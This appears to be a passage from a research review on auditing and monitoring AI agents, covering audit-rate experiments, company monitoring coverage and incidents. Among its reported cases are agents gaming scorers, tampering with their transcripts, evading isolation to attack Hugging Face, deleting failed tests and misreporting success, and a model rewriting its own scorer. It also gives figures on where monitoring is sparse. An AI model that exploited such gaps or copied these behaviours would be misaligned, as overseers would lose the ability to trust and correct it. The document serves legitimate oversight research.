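| Every answer | 100% | none | 75.7% | −26% |

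Frequent mild audits did better than rare severe ones, although the expected fine was the same. The trend is statistically clear, with a gain of between 1.6 and 6.5 points for each tenfold increase in frequency. The best audit rate is less clear. In the judges' scores, most of the improvement came between audit rates of 2% and 5%, and going from 5% to 20% added only half a point. The trustworthy grader's own scores barely differed between 2% and 5%, but rose between 5% and 20%.

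Rare fines probably worked badly because they gave the model too few examples to learn from. At a 2% rate, each training step included about ten audits. The tolerance exempted nine in ten of the starting model's answers, so at first only about one answer per step received a fine, and that fine was large enough to dominate the update. Because the problem was noisy learning, the result is weak evidence of how an agent that understood the odds would respond. The training method did not rescale rewards to dampen extreme values, so the gap might be smaller with a method that does.

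Audits could also have helped by giving the model better scores to learn from. At a 5% rate, audits raised the win rate by 1.4 points without fines and by 4.3 points with them, so the fines seem to account for about two-thirds of the improvement. The researchers did not repeat this comparison at a 20% rate, where four times as many answers received the better scores.

The targeted policy audited an answer whenever the cheap grader's score was much higher than that of a second cheap grader from a different model family. It had the best win rate of any policy that audited only some answers, but the trustworthy grader scored the resulting model's answers no higher than those of the model trained without audits. The researchers had set the threshold to select 5% of answers, but the two graders' scores differed more as training went on, so the policy audited 8.2% on average. Per thousand audits,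 targeting raised the win rate by 0.26 points and random audits at 5% raised it by 0.28. Random audits were therefore about as efficient, and much easier to plan for an overseer with a fixed number of staff.

A model can also learn to avoid whatever triggers a targeted audit. The slight bunching of answers just below the threshold, described earlier, is weak early evidence that the model had begun to do this during training.

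### Training the auditor as well

That experiment fixed the audit rates, which gave the overseer the advantage of commitment. Agarwal and colleagues instead let the auditor learn when to audit. Their solver and auditor both started as Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The solver received a programming problem and either wrote a program or declined. The auditor read the program and either wrote one test that it predicted the program would fail, or declined. The researchers also ran every program against known tests to identify errors the auditor had missed.

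Training lasted 80 rounds. Before each round, a controller chose one of eight reward tables for the two models, favouring tables that had produced good results by the developer's standards. A correct program that the auditor left alone counted as 1, a caught error as 0.5, a refusal as 0.1, a false alarm as −0.3 and a missed error as −1.

The researchers compared this with three baselines: the solver trained alone, and two versions that trained both models but never changed the rewards. The table shows the solver's reward for each outcome and its final hallucination rate, the paper's term for the share of problems it answered wrongly. The rate was 61.9% before training.

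| Training | Correct | Wrong and caught | Wrong and missed | Declined | Final share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | 1 | no auditor | 0 | 0 | 62.2% |
| Fixed, zero or one | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60.8% |
| Fixed, default | 1 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 59.8% |
| Changing | 1 | −1.8 to −0.4 | −0.55 to 0.35 | 0.1 to 0.55 | 28.6% |

The reported 52% reduction is from 59.8%, the rate for the best baseline, to 28.6%. The 32% reduction is from 84%, the rate for the model trained on zero-or-one rewards, to 56.75%, measured on 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks.

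The solver improved partly by declining more often, and it seems to have chosen fairly well which problems to decline. When the researchers made it answer every problem in the first set, it failed 86% of those it had declined and 58% of the whole set. But on LiveCodeBench it declined so often that it solved fewer problems than the model trained on zero-or-one rewards. On the developer's own scale, it did worse than even the untrained model.

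The default rewards failed in the way the inspection game predicts for an overseer that has not committed to an audit rate. As correct programs became more common, the auditor had less to gain from testing. It lost reward for a false alarm or a test that missed a bug, but not for declining to test a faulty program. Partway through training, it was declining 99.7% of the time. The solver then had no reason to decline, because an error the auditor missed earned the same 0.1 as declining, and a lucky guess earned 1. Elsewhere in the paper, Agarwal and colleagues propose hidden random review, which would guard against such a collapse, but they did not include it in these experiments.

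The comparison is weaker evidence for adaptive rewards than it appears from the headline figures. Under the zero-or-one rewards, a caught error earned the solver no less than declining, so audits could not deter errors. The default rewards did penalize caught errors, but the auditor stopped looking for them, so no baseline combined a penalty with continued audits. In two of the eight reward tables, the solver also lost reward for errors the auditor had missed, which is possible only when someone already knows the right answer.

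It is also unclear whether the controller's choices mattered. It used each of the eight tables between 8 and 11 times, about as often as a random choice would have, and its final estimates of their value were almost equal. Rotating the tables at random might have worked just as well, but no baseline tested this. Each version also had only one training run.

### Audits that depend on the agent's own report

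An overseer who is short of time might audit only the actions that the agent reports as risky, which gives the agent a reason to report none. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a small version of this problem in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*. A model answers a question and then rates, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the question influenced its answer. The auditor checks a rating by changing that part of the question three times and recording the share of times the answer changes. The model's penalty is the squared difference between its rating and this share.

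Suppose changing one part alters the answer half the time. The honest rating is 0.5, but the answer can't change in exactly half of three tests, so an honest rating still loses 0.083 on average when audited. If the chance of an audit is proportional to the rating, a rating of zero loses nothing because it is never audited. When the chance of an audit doesn't depend on the rating, an audited rating of zero loses 0.333 on average, four times as much as an audited honest rating.

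One proposed compromise is for most audits to follow the ratings while a fixed share, or floor, covers every part equally. The floor must be larger when audits are noisy. Suppose every part of the question alters the answer half the time. With three tests per audit, honest ratings do better than rating everything zero only if the floor takes up more than 25% of the audit budget. With ten tests per audit, about 9% is enough.

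They first applied these rules to a simple program that calculates the most rewarding report, using measurements from 4,000 cases. Under proportional audits, it hid 36.9% of the factors. When audits did not depend on the report, it was always honest, and with a 10% floor about 98% of its ratings were honest. The result for the floor comes only from this program, which has no habits or scruples and makes no mistakes.

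The tests on real language models used five commercial models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. Each model chose from a menu of possible reports, under instructions to maximize its expected reward. When the menu showed the expected reward for every option, the models almost always hid the factors under proportional audits and almost always reported honestly when audits did not depend on the report. This result mainly shows that the models can follow an instruction and pick the largest number from a list.

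Without those figures, the audit rule influenced their choices much less. The models could read in the description of the proportional rule that the auditor would almost never check a factor rated zero, but they often didn't work out that this loophole was worth using. Experience seems to help somewhat. When Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro played 20 rounds and saw their running score, they hid more under proportional audits, and the difference appeared early and persisted.

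Honest mistakes are another reason not to base all audits on an agent's report. In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash rated only one of ten paragraphs as important, although changing any of the ten altered its answer. Audits in proportion to its ratings would have checked only that paragraph and found the rating correct. An overseer who audits mainly what an agent flags should also audit some of the actions it describes as routine.

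### Telling a model about weak enforcement

In ordinary use, a model's input does not include a table of rewards, but it may mention that audits are rare. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models act as a purchasing assistant asked to keep costs down. The instructions included an environmental regulation requiring certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800.

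When the instructions stated the requirement without mentioning enforcement, ten of the twelve models always complied, and the other two complied 96% and 83% of the time. When the instructions also stated that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, five models still always complied. Compliance fell by 4 to 12 percentage points for four others. It fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 100% to 48% for Gemma 4 31B and from 83% to 62% for GLM 4.7 Flash.

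The fine was the same as the extra price of a certified supplier, so breaking the rule was cheaper unless an audit was certain. Okamoto and colleagues compare the effect to Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's study of day-care centres, in which parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. The parents had apparently felt a duty to be on time, but came to see lateness as something they could pay for.

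Cost does not fully explain the models' choices, and the wording of the rule seems to have mattered at least as much. In another version, an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200, so a certified supplier was cheaper on average if the chance of an audit was above one in three, but the instructions described certification as optional. Gemini complied 18% of the time, GLM 27% and Gemma 48%, while four other models always complied.

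This is a reason to be cautious about announcing audit rates. Announcing a minimum rate can make a threat credible, but if the rate is too low to deter violations, the announcement may do more harm than stating the rule without mentioning enforcement. Models differ so much that an overseer should test the exact wording on the model it plans to use.

An auditor could easily have recognized most of these violations. In 96% of more than 6,000 cases, the model mentioned the regulation in its stated reasoning and explained why it was setting the rule aside.

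### Models that believe someone is watching

A model might also change its behaviour because it believes it is being watched, even if nobody has mentioned a penalty. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, tested this in 100 debates about whether AI is conscious, each between four copies of GPT-5.2. The instructions gave one of five descriptions of who was observing. The researchers measured how much more varied the models' vocabulary became between the first round and the last.

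| What the instructions stated | Average growth in vocabulary variety |
|---|---|
| University researchers are monitoring and evaluating | 24.9% |
| Unnamed observers are monitoring and evaluating | 24.2% |
| An automated AI system is monitoring and evaluating | 22.2% |
| Nobody is monitoring | 20.6% |
| Researchers are the audience but are not monitoring | 17.7% |

After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the first and last rows was significant. There was no reliable difference between models that believed researchers were monitoring them and models that believed nobody was, which is the comparison an overseer would care about most. The order of the rows therefore suggests, but does not establish, that monitoring matters and that human observers matter more than an AI system.

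The experiment also measured writing style, and none of the debaters had a rule to break. A model could use a richer vocabulary for an examiner and still follow the same rules when unobserved. The *Blindfold* tests did count violations, but an audit notice clearly reduced them only when the hostile instructions told the model to look for such a notice. The two studies provide little evidence that models obey rules because they believe they are being watched.

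Okamoto and colleagues set the procurement experiment in an ordinary workplace chat so that the models would be less likely to recognize a test. This setting makes the results more relevant to real use, although a model could still have recognized the scenario as artificial.

### Whether a model has anything to lose

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, raise the objection that deterrence may not work on language models, because they do not fear punishment, may not remember it, and act on a prompt and an assigned character instead of their own interests. Their experiment partly supports this objection. They simulated a town whose residents were all Grok models that could steal, fight and set fire to buildings. Residents could report crimes, and the system sanctioned offenders when the evidence was good enough.

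In one study, the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Some offenders later attacked the agents that had reported them. A single agent committed at least 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. But its prompt had encouraged it to create conflict, so the sanctions ran against its instructions. The result may reflect that prompt more than the behavior of language models in general.

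A signed record of every action provided proof for 92% of reports, compared with 42% when the system relied on witnesses. The record may also have deterred the other residents from crime. Crime was lower with the record in four of five matched pairs of runs, but chance alone would produce such a result about one time in five. The researchers helped design the record system they were testing, although they registered their plans in advance and published every run.

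The objection does not apply to training, where a penalty works even if the model neither fears nor remembers it. In short trial runs, Wang and colleagues varied the expected fine and measured overrating. An expected fine of 0.1 closed 17% of the gap between no audits and auditing everything, 0.3 closed 20% and 1 closed 44%. Larger fines had larger effects, as they would for a person with something to lose. Training can also favour concealment, as Hochberg's selection model shows.

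After training, a penalty can deter a model only through the model's task or its habits. The purchasing assistants had instructions to save the company money, and a fine on the company would work against that goal. The models in the reporting experiment had instructions to maximize a reward. This kind of deterrence works only while the penalty affects something the model is trying to achieve, so it gives no protection against an agent following instructions from an attacker who doesn't care whether the company is fined.

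Much less evidence supports penalties aimed at the agent itself, such as narrower permissions. The sanctions in the simulated town are the closest test, and they did not change the main offender's behaviour. An overseer of a deployed agent should therefore rely on audits mainly to find and stop violations, and use the findings in later training to make them rarer. Blocking prohibited actions before they took effect worked far better than punishment in the town, and stopped all 341 attempted crimes over 18 runs.

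### Conditions these experiments leave out

The two training experiments used models with 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the models companies use as agents. A more capable model might learn more efficiently from rare penalties because it can generalize from fewer examples, but it might also find better ways to satisfy the auditor without doing better work. Results from small models cannot show which effect would be stronger.

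The tasks were also short. The models trained by Wang and colleagues wrote a single answer of at most 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. They could not split a violation into small steps, wait for a long period without audits, or alter a log before the auditor read it. The random draw came after the answer was complete, so the models could not find out the result while writing. These conditions make it easier to isolate the effect of audit frequency, but they remove most of the strategies that an overseer of agents worries about.

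Experiments that state the payoffs explicitly also differ from real work, where an agent would have to infer the audit rate from its own experience or from documents, then judge whether a violation was worth the risk. The reporting experiment suggests that mid-2026 models do this poorly when they get only one attempt and better when they see repeated feedback. But twenty rounds is little experience compared with what thousands of copies could collect in a shared memory.

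None of these experiments combined the two routes. A developer could train one group of agents with random audits and another without, then tell half of each group that audits had stopped and use silent audits to measure violations in all four groups. If the agents trained with audits kept to the rules after hearing that audits had stopped, training would have produced a habit. If they began to break the rules, their good behaviour would have depended on the threat of audits, and the overseer would have to keep that threat credible for as long as the agents were in use.

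## Records of how AI agents are reviewed in practice

AI companies already use agents on their own code, servers and research, and these companies' records show how much review agents receive outside experiments. AI monitors are now the main form of oversight for these agents, according to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026). Most of this monitoring is offline, meaning the monitor reads the transcript after the agent has acted.

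### How much agent activity companies monitor

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. A post on the blog ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the shares of internal traffic that the company's monitors read.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning from common agent software | Output only | All |
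| Outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| High-impact tool calls from common coding-agent software | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A second stage removes likely false alarms and leaves about 50 agent runs a week for Anthropic's researchers to read.

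The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened in the traffic with 0.2% coverage. If the system samples each call independently, a violation that takes one call has a 1 in 500 chance of reaching the monitor. If a violation is spread over 200 calls, the monitor has a 33% chance of reading at least one of them, but that call might look harmless on its own. These rates are probably out of date, since Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by the end of August the company had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

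Sampling rates also cover only logged activity. In one case that ai.rud.is describes, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was outside the logging system gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started further agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record that could confirm this.

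The best figures on OpenAI's monitoring come from outsiders. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise by one employee of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had access to OpenAI's internal code and interviewed about a dozen of its staff, partly to estimate how much agent activity the company monitored as of July 21. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports the exercise's results, including that 99.2% of activity in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring. The estimate for other internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was 75% to 94%, with substantial uncertainty in both directions. Eligible traffic may still go unread, so these figures are best treated as upper limits on the share that is read.

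Rein cites a case in which OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the run three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the agent.

### Whether anyone chooses audits at random

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* reports that people at OpenAI and Anthropic examine only what the monitors flag. OpenAI argues that this limits how much of its users' activity other people have to read, according to IT Brief Australia. Anthropic's rates imply that it does some sampling, presumably random, before the monitor reads anything. Neither company has published a programme in which people audit a random sample of the transcripts that monitors passed as harmless.

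Without such a programme, the companies cannot easily tell what their monitors miss. They test the monitors with synthetic attacks, transcripts that staff construct to contain the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do. GovAI points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many pass the later filter and reach a person. If a monitor flagged 90% of attacks and the filter kept 70% of those, reviewers would see only 63% of the attacks. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had flagged independently, which is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure the monitor's misses on real traffic.

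No AI company has published an agent audit policy computed from a security game. Anthropic's review rates look like a coverage vector, with more coverage for high-impact tool calls than for routine traffic, but nothing published suggests that anyone calculated how an agent would respond to them. Setting rates without that calculation may be reasonable while most violations come from overeager agents that don't take coverage into account, but it would be a poor way to oversee an agent that had learned which traffic gets 0.2% coverage.

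### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI changed their behaviour in response to an audit that did not exist. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tests in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, found a way to communicate on a shared message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

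The agents soon found a shortcut to the answers. They thought they couldn't use it because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained improperly. OpenAI had not implemented that check, so an agent that submitted an answer from the shortcut would have passed.

Expecting a check therefore discouraged the agents from the simplest form of cheating, but it also led them to do much worse. They spent days looking for ways to make an improper answer look legitimate, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. This fits Gans and Holden's view that stronger auditing can make the remaining violations more harmful.

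Some agents also altered the records of their own commands. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. All the alterations they found were small tests that were easy to spot, but more skilful ones would have been harder to detect. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, or around 50% under looser criteria. When agents gave a reason, they always said they wanted to deceive the automated scorer, never a human reader.

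The incident is strong evidence that agents can reason about an audit and try to defeat it, but it does not show how often agents in general do this. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unusually persistent research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and many had been given impossible tasks. OpenAI had also switched off its cyber safeguards for the tests.

### What it took to investigate

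Three investigators from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so the investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. They used about $400,000 in free API credits from OpenAI, or about $300 per transcript, though the credits also covered analysis of more than 70,000 messages and files.

The AI analysts were quick but unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and one did not make clear that an agent's misleading description of a code change was deceptive. Together they wrote well over a thousand pages, far too much to check thoroughly. GPT-5.6 Sol had also been one of the two models in the attack. The investigators saw no sign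 that it was lying to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They then asked for a broader set. Reading all the transcripts was not feasible, so they tested how complete the set was by drawing a random sample of 100 messages from the board and trying to trace each one to the agent that had written it. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

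### AI models as auditors

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested whether several models could find misbehaviour that human reviewers had labelled in some logs of agents working on METR's test tasks. At a 5% false positive rate, the best models caught nearly all the reward hacking (cheating to get a better score) and about 80% of the sandbagging.

The sandbagging cases were mostly synthetic. Researchers typically told a model to sabotage its task, then edited those instructions out of its reasoning. A model that underperformed without being told to might be harder or easier to catch, so the 80% could be too high or too low. One of the reward hacking cases should be easy for an auditor to catch, because OpenAI's o3 rewrote the function that scored its work and explained in its reasoning that every submission would now pass.

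The models that Hall and Thompson call auditors work more like monitors at these error rates. With a false positive rate of 5%, the company in the earlier example would get about five times as many flags as its staff could audit.

Hall and Thompson consider AI auditors unsuitable where it is important to catch nearly every case, but extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An overseer can correct such an estimate for the model's errors:

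violation rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (share of violations caught − false positive rate).

If a model with the true and false positive rates for sandbagging flags 6.5% of transcripts, the estimated violation rate is 2%. But if its false positive rate is really 6%, the estimate falls to 0.7%. The method therefore works for rare violations only if people have measured the false positive rate precisely on the same kind of work.

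The choice of model also matters because Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to review the logs. Hall and Thompson suspected that a different prompt would have avoided the refusals, but kept METR's original wording so that the results would be comparable. An overseer that relies on an AI auditor should count refusals as missed audits.

### How much people can review

People eventually have to judge the flagged cases, and they may disagree. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had three AI models play reviewers and label 125 agent actions as safe, needing approval or forbidden. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The most cautious reviewer called 45 actions safe and the most pragmatic called 87 safe. Because the reviewers were AI models and the set was deliberately full of difficult cases, the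 kappa is a weak guide to how much human auditors would disagree.

If people disagree as much, a change in the measured violation rate may reflect only a change of auditor. An overseer could check for this by having two people audit some of the same actions without seeing each other's verdicts.

Turan also modelled a reviewer who tires. The reviewer is perfect up to a set capacity, and each case beyond it lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 cases, sending the reviewer all 125 actions let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% through. Across the capacities Turan tried, the best share to send was 64–72%.

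Those shares shouldn't be used as targets. Two-thirds of the actions needed approval or blocking by Turan's labels, and the best share would probably be much lower in ordinary work, where most actions are harmless. Turan also assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, described earlier, paid testers missed most of the commands even at the start of a session and caught fewer as it went on. Real reviewers may therefore tire as Turan assumed, but their accuracy can be far from perfect from the start.

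*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing AI systems gradually makes people worse at it. It is a position paper that draws on research on automation and human attention and reports no new experiment. Users who face constant approval requests stop reading them closely, and those who delegate their work to AI lose practice in the skills needed to spot errors. Agents also produce intermediate steps faster than anyone can review them. If developers then train models on the approvals of inattentive users, the models may learn from the mistakes.

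The paper recommends rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and building in pauses that make them think. A few random audits would suit this advice better than a stream of approval requests, because each audit gives a person time to reconstruct what the agent did. They would also avoid the congestion that Jin and colleagues model, unless the overseer adds them to a queue that is already full.

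### What companies disclose and what nobody finds

Outsiders see only part of these records. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information about how they use and monitor AI internally. Any participant could withdraw silently before approving the release of its information, so readers cannot tell whether another company took part and left. Companies could also redact or anonymise their information, and METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on the main assessment. GovAI knows of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that have published information about offline monitoring.

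METR's later review of Anthropic shows that details missing from a public report can matter. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

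Companies can have good reasons to withhold details. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites or worked around restrictions on data. It doesn't name the organisations affected, partly because naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems. But without the names, outsiders can't check the company's judgement that the effects were minimal.

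Company disclosures omit any violations the company hasn't found. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and reported three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the AI-assisted search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across the set in August while preparing data for METR.

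Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four known cases are a small test. A search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like when it designed the search.

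### Estimating the violation rate from random audits

Searches and alerts find violations, but the number they find depends on what they look for. An overseer can estimate how many violations there are by auditing actions drawn purely at random, with the same probability for each. Suppose it audits n actions and finds no violation. If the true violation rate is v, the probability of this result is

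(1 − v)^n.

The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%, which is approximately

v = 3 / n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

For the company with 10,000 actions a day, 100 clean audits show only that the violation rate is probably below 3%, so there could still be 300 violations a day. After 30 days of clean audits, the limit falls to 0.1%, or ten violations a day, if the rate stayed the same. When audits find violations, the estimated violation rate is the share of audited actions that were violations, but the margin of error is wide in small samples. Two violations in 100 audits give an estimate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 7%.

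Some kinds of misbehaviour are common enough to measure with random audits. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe monitor evasion and severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of sessions each. In one example, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. At a rate of 2%, 100 random audits would find at least one case 87% of the time.

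The rule holds only if an audit always detects a violation. If an audit detects a violation with probability d, the upper limit after n clean audits becomes 3 / (n × d). For example, if d is 0.5, 100 clean audits show only that the violation rate is probably below 6%. An overseer could estimate d by adding synthetic violations to the sample without telling the auditors which they are. GovAI cautions that tests with synthetic attacks are informative only if the attacks resemble real ones. If agents can conceal some violations completely, no number of clean audits can put an upper limit on how many of those there are.

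The value of d may also change over time. *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute study by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 interviews with experts to examine the evidence that overseers rely on, including models' behaviour and written reasoning. It concludes that this evidence will probably erode unless developers act to preserve it. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents aimed to alter the record of their actions but showed little inclination to alter their reasoning, so investigators could read it. Overseers should measure d again whenever they adopt a new model.

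Audits must also be independent. If staff audit 100 actions by reading five sessions of 20 actions each, and violations tend to occur in the same sessions, the sample may give little more information than five independent audits.

The audit rates that deter violations best often give poor estimates of how many occur. To estimate the total, an overseer that audits 20% of data exports and 0.1% of small payments has to count each violation it finds in an export as five and each one in a payment as 1,000, so a single finding can change the estimate enormously. Several of the best policies in the earlier example left exports unaudited, which would leave the overseer with no estimate for exports. The company could avoid this by reserving ten of its 100 daily audits for a purely random draw. A month of clean results from that draw would put the overall violation rate below about 1%.

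A developer could do the same with the transcripts that its monitors pass. If Anthropic's researchers read 50 randomly chosen agent runs a week in addition to the 50 flagged ones and found no violations in a year, the violation rate would probably be below 0.12% of runs, assuming they recognised every violation they read.

Random audits are almost useless for counting the rarest incidents. Anthropic found four serious incidents in 481 million transcripts. If there were no others, a random sample would need about 250 million transcripts to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Only a targeted search can realistically find incidents that rare, but it cannot show how many it missed.
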